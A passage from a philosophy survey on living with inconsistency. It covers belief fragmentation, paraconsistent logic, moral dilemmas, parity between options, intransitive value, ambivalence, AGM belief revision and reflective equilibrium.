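Fragmentation can help you cope with a small memory. Having your beliefs about Baltimore available in Baltimore, and your beliefs about New Brunswick in New Brunswick, saves effort. In *Seeing and believing* (2008), Egan argued that fragmentation can also protect you from unreliable sources of belief. If you keep the beliefs from such a source in a separate fragment, they can't mislead you about everything else. Similarly, a student whose philosophy class has convinced her that nothing causes anything may do well not to rely on that belief when she plays billiards.

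These examples support the limited conclusion that holding two conflicting beliefs, one well supported and one badly supported, can be better than holding only the badly supported one. Holding only the well-supported belief would normally be better still, but people can't always choose which beliefs to lose.

### Whether fragmentation explains too much

If we can posit as many fragments as we like, we can explain anything a person does. A man who points north correctly on Mondays and wrongly on Tuesdays would just have one fragment for each day. In *Against fragmentation*, Norby argues that this makes the theory empty. According to the theory, a person will act on a belief when the fragment containing it is active. But a fragment counts as active only when it guides what the person does, so the explanation is circular.

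Norby also doubts that fragments correspond to anything in psychology. Whether someone remembers a fact depends on cues, such as seeing the letters "Sal" when trying to think of the capital of Oregon. Two facts in the same memory system can have different cues, so a person may use one and forget the other. Norby thinks that if psychologists discover which cues bring back which beliefs, we can predict behaviour from the cues and don't need the fragments.

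The weaker claim that people act on their beliefs in some situations doesn't distinguish belief from other attitudes, because people sometimes act on those too. Suppose you tell me that the man with the gold tooth stole your hat. I know his tooth isn't gold, but I may go along with your description to keep the conversation moving. I then act in one situation as if his tooth were gold, without believing it.

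Elga and Rayo reply that the situations in an access table mustn't be too specific. A good table accounts for as much of a person's behaviour as possible while remaining reasonably simple. Jack's table meets this standard, since after observing how he answers a few questions we can predict what he'll do with a letter or at a neighbour's door. These predictions could be wrong, so the theory isn't empty in his case. Positing separate fragments for Mondays and Tuesdays would give us no new predictions unless the man also behaved differently in other ways on those days.

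But even with this reply, we must still judge which situations count as alike. Egan calls this an urgent open question. Elga and Rayo deliberately avoid claims about how the brain stores information, although they cite experiments in which people used their knowledge differently in different contexts. Norby is right that we need psychology to predict when Jack will remember his neighbour's name.

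The theory also explains too little in some cases. Schwarz's blog post *Logical omniscience* describes him making a chess move that allows his opponent to checkmate him in two moves. He knows every relevant fact about the pieces and can combine two or three of them, but not seven or eight. It isn't plausible that he keeps the rules and the position in separate fragments while playing.

Elga and Rayo's *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (2021) extends the theory by allowing more of the obvious consequences of people's beliefs to become available as their attention shifts. But *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* presents an objection to this approach, adapted from Bjerring and Tang. Someone may see that one formula entails a second, and that the second entails a third, but miss that the first entails the third. If each fragment is perfectly coherent, any fragment that contains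 the first two facts also contains the last. The article proposes instead that people are limited by how they process information, not only by how they divide it up. For example, a simple machine that compares two formulas at a time could recognise each short step without recognising the long one.

Lai (2025), in *Fragmentation and the Preface Paradox*, nevertheless uses fragmentation to argue that the historian isn't inconsistent. If her beliefs are fragmented, Lai argues, a principle that treats them as a single system doesn't apply to her. If they are unified and she has perfect access to them, she has no grounds for admitting in her preface that the book contains an error. Lai compares her to someone who writes a book containing only two claims, remembers both and the reasons for them, and absurdly adds that one of them is false.

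Neither half of this argument works well. Even if the consistency principle doesn't apply to the historian, her 301 beliefs can't all be true. Perfect access to her beliefs also wouldn't make her evidence about the past perfect. The two-claim book is absurd because she would be 98 percent sure that both claims were true. With 300 claims she should expect mistakes, however vividly she remembers each one. Lai reports Peter Klein's view that such a large inconsistent set of beliefs is praiseworthy, because it indicates openness to new evidence. The historian's beliefs are inconsistent because her evidence is limited, whereas Lewis's were inconsistent because of the way he used his memory.

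### Logic without explosion

Fragmentation makes a contradiction harmless by keeping its two halves apart. A paraconsistent logic allows the halves to meet but blocks explosion, so that a contradiction no longer entails every statement. One of the simplest is LP, short for "logic of paradox", which the philosopher Graham Priest presented in 1979. In LP a statement can be only true, only false, or both true and false. The basic rules are familiar:

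- "Not p" is true if p is false, and false if p is true.
- "p or q" is true if at least one of p and q is true, and false if both are false.
- An argument is valid if its conclusion is true whenever all its premises are true. Being both true and false counts as being true.

The argument for explosion went from a contradiction about income tax to the conclusion that penguins can fly. Let p be "income tax is legitimate" and q be "penguins can fly". Suppose that p is both true and false, and q is only false. The rules then give these values:

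| Statement | Value |
|---|---|
| p | both |
| not p | both |
| p or q | both |
| q | only false |

Inferring "p or q" from p is still valid. The next step, inferring q from "p or q" and "not p", is invalid because here both premises are true (and also false) but the conclusion is only false. In classical logic, "not p" rules out p and leaves only q, but in LP "not p" doesn't rule out p, because p can be both true and false.

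You can use a logic like LP without believing that any contradiction is true. Suppose a hospital's database gives two dates of birth for the same patient. The value "both" can just mean that the database contains both answers, not that both are correct, and LP prevents the mistake from affecting every other record until someone removes it.

Early calculus is another example. To find the slope of x², mathematicians took a tiny change h and calculated ((x + h)² − x²)/h, which equals 2x + h. They dropped the h and got 2x. Dividing by h requires that h isn't zero, but dropping it treats h as zero. In 2004 Bryson Brown and Priest modelled this reasoning by putting the two assumptions in separate chunks and allowing only certain results to pass from one to the other. The method gives the right answers, and nobody has to believe that a number is both zero and not zero. It closely resembles fragmentation,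 except that the person reasoning can use it on purpose.

Priest goes further. He is a dialetheist, which means he believes that some contradictions are true. The best-known example is the sentence "This sentence is false." If the sentence is true, it is false, as it says. If it is false, what it says is right, so it is true. Many philosophers look for a flaw in this reasoning, but Priest accepts that the sentence is both true and false. His claim is much stronger than Makinson's, because the historian thinks that at least one of her beliefs is false and would correct it if she knew which one, while a dialetheist thinks that both halves of the contradiction are true and sees nothing to correct.

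LP wouldn't help the historian either, because it keeps agglomeration. She could still combine her 300 claims into the statement that the whole book is correct, which contradicts her preface. LP would stop her from inferring from this contradiction that penguins can fly, but it wouldn't explain why she shouldn't believe the contradiction.

The most common objection to LP is that it gives up inferences people need every day. If your keys are either in your coat or on your desk, and they aren't in your coat, you conclude that they are on your desk. The argument for explosion uses the same kind of inference, which is invalid in LP. The inference from "p" and "if p then q" to "q" is also invalid in LP when "if p then q" just means "not p or q".

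Priest replies that these inferences fail only when a contradiction is true. If "the keys are in your coat" is false and not also true, then "the keys are in your coat or on your desk" can be true only if they are on your desk. So people can assume that a subject is free of contradictions until they find one, and reason classically in the meantime. Priest later built this assumption into a version of LP that assumes no more contradictions than the premises require. When the premises are consistent, this version gives the same conclusions as classical logic.

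This is a good reply in the case of the keys and the coat, and someone who only wants to contain errors in a database can accept it too. But dialetheists also have to explain how they can disagree with anyone. If you tell a dialetheist that the keys are not in the coat, he could accept this and still believe that they are in the coat. Priest answers that rejecting a statement is different from accepting its negation, and that people can do the first without the second. Dialetheists then need a rule against accepting and rejecting the same statement, so they too have to forbid some combinations of attitudes.

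## The view that conflicting values need not be reconciled

Some philosophers think that when two values conflict, people can often reasonably go on holding both. They think many of these conflicts are like Mary's. She has promised to meet one friend at the airport and another at the gym, and she can't do both. The historian would drop one of her 300 claims if she knew which one was false, but both of Mary's promises bind her, and learning more about them won't change that. If these philosophers are right, conflicting obligations, gaps in preferences and ambivalence needn't be signs that anything has gone wrong.

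### Whether dilemmas are contradictory

Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in occupied France whose brother had died in the German offensive of 1940. The student wanted to join the Free French and fight, but he lived with his mother and was her only consolation. Suppose that he ought to do each of these things and that neither obligation overrides the other. Philosophers call this a moral dilemma, and some argue that it is impossible, because it leads to the same contradiction as Mary's two promises. By agglomeration the student ought to do both things, but "ought" implies "can", so it is not the case that he ought to do both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have tried three ways out:

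| What they give up | Who | What follows for the student |
|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas | Earl Conee, Michael Zimmerman | He doesn't have both obligations |
| Agglomeration | Bernard Williams, Bas van Fraassen | He ought to do each, but not both |
| "Ought" implies "can" | E. J. Lemmon, Roger Trigg | He can have an obligation he is unable to meet |

Agglomeration, the principle that if you ought to do each of two things then you ought to do both, seems the easiest principle to give up, because other words of praise, such as "sensible", don't agglomerate either. For example, it may be sensible to buy either of two houses but not to buy both.

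However, a second argument derives a contradiction without agglomeration. Its first premise is that no action is both obligatory and forbidden. Its second is that if someone ought to do one thing, and doing it makes another unavoidable, he ought to do the other too. The student ought to join the Free French, which means leaving his mother, so he ought to leave her. But he also ought to stay with her, so leaving her is forbidden as well, which contradicts the first premise.

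Defenders of dilemmas usually reject the assumption about unavoidable things. They can point out that the Good Samaritan ought to bandage the wounded traveller, which he can do only if the traveller has wounds, yet it isn't true that the traveller ought to have wounds. But the wounds aren't something the Samaritan does, so limiting the assumption to a person's own actions removes this counterexample and leaves the student's problem. Defenders therefore need another reason to reject the assumption, and if their only reason is that dilemmas seem real, the two sides are at a standoff.

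Philosophers who deny that there are genuine moral dilemmas have trouble with cases like the one in William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*. A guard in a Nazi camp tells Sophie to choose which of her two children will live, and says that both will die if she refuses. Her duty to one child can't override her duty to the other, because it is the same duty. Zimmerman answers that her only obligation is to save one or the other. Most people would say the same about a swimmer who can reach only one of two drowning strangers. In Sophie's case this answer seems to leave something out, since we would expect her to feel terrible whichever child she saved.

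### What remains of a defeated obligation

Williams started from that feeling in his 1965 essay "Ethical Consistency". He compared conflicts between obligations with conflicts between beliefs and between desires. If a woman discovers that the pharmacy closes at seven, she stops believing that it closes at six, and nothing of the old belief remains for her to regret. But if she wants to go to a concert and have dinner with a friend on the same evening, choosing the concert doesn't show that her wish for dinner was a mistake, and she may still regret missing it. Williams thought that obligations are more like desires in this respect. The student may be sure that he was right to join the Free French and still regret leaving his mother, because his obligation to her remains.

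Some defenders of dilemmas draw the stronger conclusion that the student does wrong whatever he does. They argue that he should feel guilty either way and that guilt is appropriate only for wrongdoing. But an army medic who has to amputate a soldier's leg without enough anaesthetic will regret the pain she causes without thinking that she did wrong. Anyone who insists that the student should feel guilt, and not just regret, is assuming that he did wrong. Guilt isn't always tied to wrongdoing either. In another example from the encyclopedia, a seven-year-old boy sleds under the car of a careful driver and dies. The driver isn't to blame, but it would be strange if he calmly announced that he had nothing to feel guilty about.

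Fives (2024) objects that Williams also has to explain why anyone should regret not acting on a reason that other reasons have defeated. In an example from the philosopher W. D. Ross, someone who breaks a minor promise in order to help a person in need hasn't done wrong, but he should make it up to the person he let down. A belief that turns out to be false leaves no such obligation. So Williams can be right that obligations resemble desires even if the student does nothing wrong.

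Ruth Barcan Marcus also believed in dilemmas, but she denied that they make anyone's principles inconsistent. She counted principles as consistent if they can all be followed in some possible world. The student's principles can, because in a world without the war he could look after his mother and fail nobody. Even "he ought to join" and "he ought not to join" don't strictly contradict each other, because the contradictory of "he ought to join" is "it is not the case that he ought to join". This defends the student's principles taken by themselves, but it doesn't answer the two arguments above, which produce a contradiction by adding further principles. Marcus also concluded that people should arrange their lives and institutions so that obligations seldom conflict. That advice would have helped Mary, who could have checked her diary, but not the student, who couldn't have prevented the war.

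### A legal career and a thousand dollars

A conflict between values can also leave someone unable to rank her options. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, asks readers to compare a career as a corporate lawyer with one as a philosopher, described so that neither seems better. If the two careers were equally good, adding $1,000 to the lawyer's salary would make law better, but it doesn't seem to. So neither career is better, and they aren't equally good either.

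This small-improvement argument has the same structure as the example of the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, but it concerns which career is better, not which one somebody prefers. If the argument works, incomplete preferences can be accurate. A woman who forced herself to rank the careers would be inventing a difference between them, even if the ranking protected her from traders.

Philosophers have explained such cases in four ways:

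| Explanation | How the two careers compare | Why $1,000 doesn't settle the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | One is better or they are equal, but we can't tell which | It might settle it without our knowing |
| Incomparability | No comparison between them holds | There is no balance for it to tip |
| Vagueness | It is indeterminate which is better | The case is still a borderline one |
| Parity | They are comparable in a fourth way, "on a par" | Small gains don't always upset parity |

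The first explanation is plausible for careers, which are hard to assess, but less so for drinks. Chang imagines someone who finds that coffee tastes neither better nor worse to her than jasmine tea, and that a slightly more fragrant tea wouldn't taste better than the coffee. She has tasted both, so it is hard to see what fact about her own taste she could be missing.

To rule out incomparability, Chang compares Mozart with Michelangelo, supposing that neither is more creative and that they aren't equally creative. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, a very bad sculptor. Chang then imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, running from Talentlessi to Michelangelo. She argues that one tiny improvement in a single respect can't make a sculptor who was comparable with Mozart incomparable with him. Mozart must therefore be comparable with every sculptor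 in the series, including Michelangelo, and since none of the three usual relations holds between them, there must be a fourth.

The weak point is the claim about tiny improvements, which Chang acknowledges has exceptions. Suppose we call one outcome better than another only if somebody gains and nobody loses. An outcome that gives two people 10 and 9 units of well-being is then incomparable with one that gives them 9 and 10. But if the first person's share in the second outcome rises from 9 to 10, that outcome becomes better. Chang replies that the claim holds where we can balance one respect against another, as we do with salary and working conditions. *Parity and Comparability* objects that the argument begs the question. This seems right, since anyone who believes that Mozart and Michelangelo are incomparable already thinks that comparability ends somewhere along the series.

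The series also resembles the puzzle about how many grains of sand make a heap, which suggests that "more creative" is merely vague. John Broome defends this explanation. Chang answers that we can settle borderline cases by decree. If Herbert is borderline bald, we can decide to call him bald, and there is nothing left to argue about. But an appointments committee that can't decide which of two philosophers has shown more talent wouldn't resolve its question by tossing a coin and declaring the winner more talented. This difference between the cases is real, but it may come from how much depends on the answer. Many people would also dislike settling by decree whether a borderline adult is old enough to stand trial.

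Whichever explanation is correct, the woman with no preference between the careers isn't making a mistake. Even if one career is better, she has no way of knowing which.

### A chain of pains

Cyclic preferences seem harder to defend than gaps. But Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin have argued that "better than" may itself run in a circle, in which case someone with cyclic preferences could be ranking things correctly. Rachels (1998), in *Hedonic Value*, describes 26 possible lives:

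- A: one year of excruciating agony
- B: 100 years of slightly milder pain
- C: 10,000 years of pain slightly milder again
- and so on, down to Z: 10^50 years of mild pain

Suppose A is a year of agony, B is 100 years of slightly milder pain, and each later option is much longer and slightly milder than the one before, until Z is only mild pain. B seems worse than A, because a slight relief hardly makes up for 99 more years of pain. C seems worse than B for the same reason, and so on down to Z. If "better than" is transitive, A must be better than Z. Yet many people would choose mild pain of any duration over a year of agony.

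Temkin (2014), in *Rethinking the Good*, reports asking thousands of people similar questions. He estimates that over 95 percent choose the shorter, slightly worse pain when they compare adjacent cases. About as many say that one extra mosquito bite a month, for a life of any length, is better than two years of torture.

One objection is that the chain might never reach mild pain, because each step could be smaller than the last, as in Zeno's paradox of Achilles and the tortoise. Carlson replies in *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox* that we can make every step the same size without making the comparisons less plausible. People can't distinguish infinitely many levels of pain anyway.

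Another objection is that nobody can imagine how much badness builds up over 10^50 years. A year contains about ten million stretches of three seconds. If a million years of mild pain are worse than three seconds of agony, and the badness of a pain is the sum of the badness of its parts, then ten trillion years of mild pain are worse than a year of agony. Rachels finds the three-second comparison too hard to decide directly, so he rejects the claim that the million years are worse because he is more confident that badness adds up in this way and that Z is true. That is a reasonable way to choose between inconsistent beliefs, but it makes his case depend on a judgment about a length of time no one can imagine.

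People may also misjudge the neighbouring lives. *Heuristics and biases in a purported counterexample* attributes the cycle to a mental shortcut based on similarity. When two options are almost alike in one respect, people tend to ignore that respect. They would then ignore the small difference in intensity at each step, even though 25 such differences add up to the gap between agony and mild discomfort. Rachels replies that the steps near the top look right even when we attend to intensity, since no one thinks a slight relief from severe pain is worth suffering a hundred times as long.

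### Whether "better" has to be transitive

Broome and others reply that transitivity is part of what "better" means. They argue that "better" is a comparative like "hotter", and anyone who says that A is hotter than B, B is hotter than C, and C is hotter than A has misunderstood the word "hotter". On this view, we can know that one of the judgments about the pains is false without knowing which.

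Some relations that sound like comparatives are not transitive, though. Muñoz (2022), in *Sources of transitivity*, discusses "ertnog", a word Toby Handfield invented. One person is "more ertnog" than another if he is at least two inches taller, or if their heights differ by less than two inches and he is heavier. Suppose three men are 70, 71 and 72 inches tall and weigh 200, 180 and 160 pounds, respectively. The first is more ertnog than the second, who is more ertnog than the third, who is more ertnog than the first.

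Muñoz sees a similar pattern in a decision Temkin once faced about buying a fireplace. A cheap one seemed worth $800 and a nicer one worth $300 more, but $1,100 seemed too much for any fireplace. So cycles can arise whenever we combine several dimensions other than by adding them up. A defender of transitivity can answer that "more ertnog" isn't a real comparative, because there is no ertnogness to have more of. Temkin's feelings about the fireplaces also look more like a reason to reconsider his budget than evidence about value.

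Nebel (2018), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, offers a stronger reply that doesn't assume transitivity. He uses a chain of lives in which the pain doubles in length at each step, and adds three years of ecstasy to every life. Suppose this is just enough to make the first life neutral, neither good nor bad. The later lives seem to get worse and worse, so some of them are bad. If anything worse than something bad is itself bad, then the last life is bad. But the first life, with its year of agony, seems worse than the last, so it must be bad too, which contradicts the assumption that it is neutral.

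Anyone who accepts all the judgments about pain must therefore say that something can be worse than a bad life without being bad. It is much easier to believe that one of the judgments is wrong. Nebel suspects that the chain is a version of the heap puzzle. Hájek and Rabinowicz suggest that some steps in such chains lead only to something "almost better", a relation that can form a cycle.

Temkin no longer says that transitivity fails. He now thinks that transitivity, the judgments about neighbouring pains, and the judgment about the two ends of the chain can't all be true, and compares himself to a juggler who must drop a ball but can't bear to drop any. By the rule about doubts, his doubt about at least one of the three should be a third or more. Which one he gives up matters a lot. For example, a buyer who narrows seven cars to one by comparing two at a time and discarding the loser relies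 on transitivity, since otherwise a car discarded early might beat the winner.

Rachels thinks that people could cope without transitivity. Someone who knows that three options form a cycle can avoid the money pump by keeping the one she has, even though she knows that another is better. This is a version of the resolute shopper's reply, and it means giving up the idea that a rational person always takes the better of two options.

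### Wholeheartedness and ambivalence

Someone who can't rank two careers may have to go on wanting both, which Harry Frankfurt thought a misfortune. In *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right* (2005), he starts from the observation that people can step back from their desires, stand behind some and disown others. A smoker who has decided to quit still craves cigarettes, but he has taken a side against the craving. Frankfurt calls people ambivalent only when they haven't taken a side, so that there is no single answer to what they really want. His ideal is wholeheartedness, which means standing behind what one cares about without reservation.

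*In Praise of Ambivalence* lists three charges that Frankfurt and like-minded philosophers bring against ambivalence. The first is that it prevents people from settling what they want, which they must do to govern themselves. The second is that it keeps them from fully affirming their choices, and so deprives their lives of meaning. The third is that it makes them defeat their own purposes, as when a woman books a wedding hall in the morning and looks at flats for one in the afternoon.

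Patricia Marino disputes this in *Ambivalence, valuational inconsistency, and the divided self* (2011). She counts two values as inconsistent only if no possible world contains both valued things, which is close to Marcus's test for rules. By this standard, a mother who wants more time for her work and more time for her children has consistent values, because a longer day would give her both. A man has inconsistent values if he wants his brother's business to succeed and, out of rivalry, also wants it to fail. Marino argues that his position is no more irrational than the mother's. Neither can have everything they value, and she may waver as much as he does.

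This is a good answer to the charge of self-defeat, which applies to what people do, not what they value. The woman with the wedding hall can marry and stop looking at flats while still valuing her independence. The answer also shows that the two philosophers disagree less than they seem to. If Sartre's student joins the Free French and misses his mother every day, Frankfurt can still call him wholehearted, provided he stands behind his decision. They disagree about a student who leaves but still endorses both lives equally. Frankfurt would say that he has failed to make up his mind. But if the two lives really are on a par, his divided attitude may accurately reflect their value.

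Marino (2013) argues in *Moral Coherence and Principle Pluralism* that the usual methods for making moral views coherent favour theories with few, simple principles, and so are unfair to people who hold several. She would require only "case consistency", treating similar cases alike unless there is a morally relevant difference. A doctor may value both honesty and kindness even if they often conflict. But if she tells one patient a painful truth and hides it from another, she must be able to point to a morally relevant difference between the patients.

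### Dworkin on the unity of value

Ronald Dworkin thought that philosophers accept such conflicts too quickly. In *Justice for Hedgehogs* (2011), he argued that values, properly interpreted, support one another. Suppose a colleague asks what you think of a bad draft. Honesty seems to require a blunt answer, which kindness seems to forbid. Dworkin would ask why honesty and kindness matter before concluding that they conflict. If kindness means concern for how your colleague's life goes, and not just for his current mood, it may also favour telling him the draft is bad before he submits it.

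Dworkin treated liberty and equality in the same way. He thought it more plausible to define liberty as the freedom to do as you wish with what is rightfully yours, while respecting the rights of others, than as the freedom to do whatever you like. Every law would restrict liberty in the second sense, including the law against murder. Under Dworkin's definition, a fair tax takes nothing from Ravi that liberty protects, so he can believe in both liberty and redistribution without conflict.

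Dworkin's deeper reason concerns what makes a moral claim true. He thought we can defend an account of liberty only by giving moral reasons that come from other values, and he denied that there are separate facts about liberty and equality that might turn out to clash. A claim that two values conflict therefore needs its own moral argument, and so does a claim that neither of two options is better. Until someone supplies one, Dworkin thought, we should respond to a hard case by admitting that we are uncertain. This is a fair challenge to people who conclude that neither option is better just because they can't decide, but Chang's coffee drinker can meet it, because she has positive evidence about how the two drinks taste to her.

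Reinterpretation can become rationalisation, as it would if Ravi decided that income tax was really a membership fee. To guard against this, Dworkin requires each new interpretation to be convincing in its own right and to fit everything else the person believes. Williams, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006), thought ethical life too untidy for any systematic theory. His worry was different from Dworkin's. A citizen may accept that a law is just and still resent the loss of freedom, and Williams thought a definition of liberty should leave room for that complaint. Dworkin could answer that the citizen has lost something he wanted but had no right to. This answer is persuasive about taxes but less so about the student, because his mother had a claim on him whatever he owed his country.

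## The view that inconsistency should be repaired, and the methods for doing it

Philosophers who favour repair think Ravi should use the contradiction in his beliefs about taxes to find his mistake, and then correct it without giving up beliefs he has no reason to doubt. If he only limits the effects of the contradiction, he keeps his mistake, and if he drops whichever belief is less convenient, he may lose the one he was right about. The standard methods are the logic of belief revision, which philosophers and computer scientists developed together, and reflective equilibrium, which philosophers mostly use for moral views.

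### The black swan

The dominant theory of belief revision comes from *On the logic of theory change*, a 1985 paper by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who also discovered the preface paradox. The theory is known by their initials, AGM. It has three operations:

- Expansion adds a claim and removes nothing.
- Contraction removes a claim, along with enough other beliefs that the rest no longer imply it.
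- Revision adds a claim and removes whatever would make the result inconsistent.

In revision (*), a person with beliefs K accepts a new claim p by first removing the negation of p (contraction, ÷) and then adding p (expansion, +). Philosophers call this the Levi identity, after Isaac Levi: K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p.

In an example of Gärdenfors's, a woman has four beliefs about a bird in a trap:

1. The bird is a swan.
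2. The bird comes from Sweden.
3. Sweden is part of Europe.
4. All European swans are white.

Then she learns that the bird is black. Her four beliefs imply that it is white, so she has to give up at least one of them. Giving up any one is enough, because the other three are compatible with the bird being black, so she has no logical reason to prefer one of the four options.

If she kept only the beliefs that survive under every option, she would lose all four, because each is missing from one of the options. AGM instead lets her select the best option or, if several are tied for best, keep the beliefs they share. For example, if she is equally ready to doubt that the bird is a swan and that it comes from Sweden, and readier to doubt either than the other two beliefs, she drops both and keeps the rest.

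To choose an option, she needs to rank her beliefs by what Gärdenfors called entrenchment. A belief is more entrenched the more useful it is for explaining things and guiding inquiry, and she should give up the least entrenched beliefs first. Gärdenfors thought that people should generally keep laws of nature and give up single facts, because laws explain more. Following this advice, she would keep her generalisation about European swans and perhaps conclude that the bird had escaped from a shipment of Australian black swans. But if a ring on its leg showed that it had hatched in Sweden, she would do better to give up the generalisation. She would then have to choose a replacement, such as "all European swans except this one are white" or "all European swans outside Sweden are white".

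The ranking therefore largely determines which beliefs are given up, but AGM offers little guidance on how to find it. Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, count this lack of guidance among the main obstacles to using the theory in computer programs. The ranking must also be complete, meaning that of any two beliefs, one is at least as entrenched as the other. This follows from Gärdenfors's rules, under which a belief is at least as entrenched as anything that implies it, and "A and B" is at least as entrenched as one of A and B. A similar assumption seemed doubtful for preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes a version by Lindström and Rabinowicz that drops completeness, with the result that removing a belief can have more than one acceptable outcome.

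### The postulates and their problems

AGM has six basic postulates for revision:

- **Success**: the person believes the new claim.
- **Consistency**: her revised beliefs are consistent, unless the new claim contradicts itself.
- **Vacuity**: if the new claim is compatible with her old beliefs, she gives up none of them.
- **Inclusion**: she adds only the new claim and what follows from it together with her old beliefs.
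- **Closure**: she believes everything that follows from her revised beliefs.
- **Extensionality**: logically equivalent claims lead to the same revision.

Success is controversial because under AGM the woman must accept the new claim, even if she decides that the bird only looks black because it is covered in oil. Makinson later proposed a version of AGM with a core of protected beliefs, in which people reject any new claim that contradicts the core.

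Closure causes more trouble for someone like Ravi. Because of explosion, an inconsistent person who satisfies closure believes everything. There is then only one inconsistent state of belief, and it doesn't show which beliefs Ravi started with. AGM can therefore keep a consistent person consistent, but it can't repair an existing inconsistency.

The solution is to represent Ravi's beliefs with a belief base, which lists only the beliefs he holds independently and leaves out those that merely follow from them. He can then remove the less entrenched beliefs from the list until the contradiction disappears.

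Belief bases also capture some of the reasons people have for their beliefs. In the encyclopedia's example, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs independently, while Bob believes Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if her party supports it. When they learn that the party won't support it, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, but Bob now expects that she won't. A theory that represented only the two beliefs they initially shared would treat Abe and Bob alike.

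The most disputed postulate is recovery, a rule for contraction under which removing a belief and then adding it back restores everything you lost. It is meant to stop people from giving up more than they have to, and it works for someone who loses and then regains the belief that she has a dollar in her pocket. But suppose a man reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend tells him that the book is a novel, so he stops believing that she had any children. He then learns from a reliable source that she did have a child. Recovery requires him to believe again that she had both a son and a daughter, though his only source for this is the novel.

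Recovery has this result because it makes him keep the belief that if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son and a daughter. He had no independent grounds for that belief, so with a belief base he would lose it along with the rest. It has proved difficult to drop recovery without using belief bases. In one of the more plausible attempts, if a scholar believes that her car is outside and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*, there is at least one of these seemingly unrelated beliefs that she can't give up without also giving up the other.

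The original theory also covers only one change at a time. The woman with the bird ends up with new beliefs but no new ranking, and she will need one the next time she has to revise her beliefs. Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed further postulates for repeated revision in 1997. Under one of them, if someone learns one thing and then learns something that contradicts it, her final beliefs should be the same as if she had learned only the second. There have been many proposals since, but no agreement.

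Lin's *Belief Revision Theory* gives an example in which repeated revision raises a problem even for vacuity. A woman believes that Verdi is Italian and that Bizet and Satie are French. She learns that Verdi and Bizet are compatriots, so she no longer has a view about either man's nationality, but she still believes that Satie is French. Then she learns that Verdi and Satie are compatriots. This is compatible with what she now believes, so by vacuity she must keep believing that Satie is French and conclude that all three are. Yet it seems reasonable for her to wonder whether all three are Italian. A defender of vacuity could reply that she would then be giving up two of her original beliefs instead of one. That may be right, but the reply appeals to beliefs she no longer holds, and vacuity applies only to her current ones.

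### Reflective equilibrium

AGM keeps the new claim fixed and adjusts the old beliefs to fit it. When a moral principle conflicts with a judgment about a particular case, it is less obvious which to revise. Nelson Goodman discussed a similar problem about rules of inference in the 1950s. He argued that we justify rules by showing that they fit the inferences we accept, and inferences by showing that they fit the rules. When the two conflict, we change whichever we are more willing to change. Goodman admitted that this was circular but thought the circle was virtuous.

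John Rawls applied the idea to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and called the result reflective equilibrium. Knight's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. It starts from "considered judgments", the judgments a person makes with confidence when she is well informed and calm and has nothing to gain. In narrow reflective equilibrium, she finds principles that fit these judgments, making only minor changes to the judgments. In wide reflective equilibrium, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from fields such as psychology and economics, and she may revise any of her judgments, principles or theories.

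Suppose Nora believes that people should always save as many lives as they can. This fits her judgment that a bystander may divert a runaway trolley from a track with five people on it to a track with one. Then someone asks whether she would push a large man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, which would kill him but save the five. She is sure this would be wrong, surer than she is of her principle. She therefore adds an exception to the principle, that people should never save lives by using someone's death as a means. The person on the side track dies too, but his death does nothing to save the others. Nora's principle now fits both judgments, and she has reached a narrow equilibrium.

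In the second round, she reads Peter Singer, who thinks we shouldn't trust our reaction to the footbridge case. In a 2001 study, Joshua Greene and colleagues found that brain areas associated with emotion were more active when people considered cases like pushing the man than cases like diverting the trolley. Singer suggests that we evolved to react strongly to violence at close quarters, which our ancestors often faced, but not to killing by means that have existed for only a century or two. He thinks this difference has no moral importance.

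To find out whether the push is what bothers her, Nora imagines dropping the man through a trapdoor by pulling a lever. This seems almost acceptable to her, although her new principle forbids it. She agrees with Singer that the difference between a push and a lever can't matter morally, so she has to judge the two cases alike. Her principle also explains why a surgeon may not kill a healthy visitor to save five patients with his organs, and she is very confident about that. So she keeps the principle and changes her judgment about the trapdoor, deciding that using it would be just as wrong as pushing. In the first round, she had instead changed a principle to fit a judgment.

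Norman Daniels, who did much to develop the wide version, added that the background theories need some support of their own. If Nora distrusted her emotions only because she already wanted to save the most lives, Singer's theory would give that principle no extra support.

### Prejudice and disagreement

Richard Brandt objected that a person's confidence in a moral belief is no reason to think it is true. If Nora's judgments are prejudices, the method may only organise them. Starting from considered judgments doesn't prevent this, because people can be calm, well informed and disinterested but still bigoted. Requiring confidence might make things worse. Knight imagines someone with far-right views who feels a faint sympathy for equality. If he had to ignore his hesitant judgments, he would lose the ones most likely to change his mind.

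Defenders answer that this is mainly a problem for narrow equilibrium. In the wide version, the bigot has to consider arguments against his principles and explanations of where his attitudes came from. Nobody could remove all the bad judgments in advance without already knowing which were bad.

This reply assumes that reflection helps, but some evidence is discouraging. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found in 2015 that the order and wording of moral cases influenced professional philosophers' judgments, and that neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. Knight replies that people who know about such effects can compensate for them. Nora could, for example, consider her cases in several orders. But this only works for biases that people know about.

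Some people also start from views so extreme that no argument moves them. Knight compares them to a scientist with an unshakeable belief in creationism, who can follow every procedure and still reach unreasonable conclusions. The comparison is fair, and it means that reaching an equilibrium doesn't guarantee that a person's views are justified.

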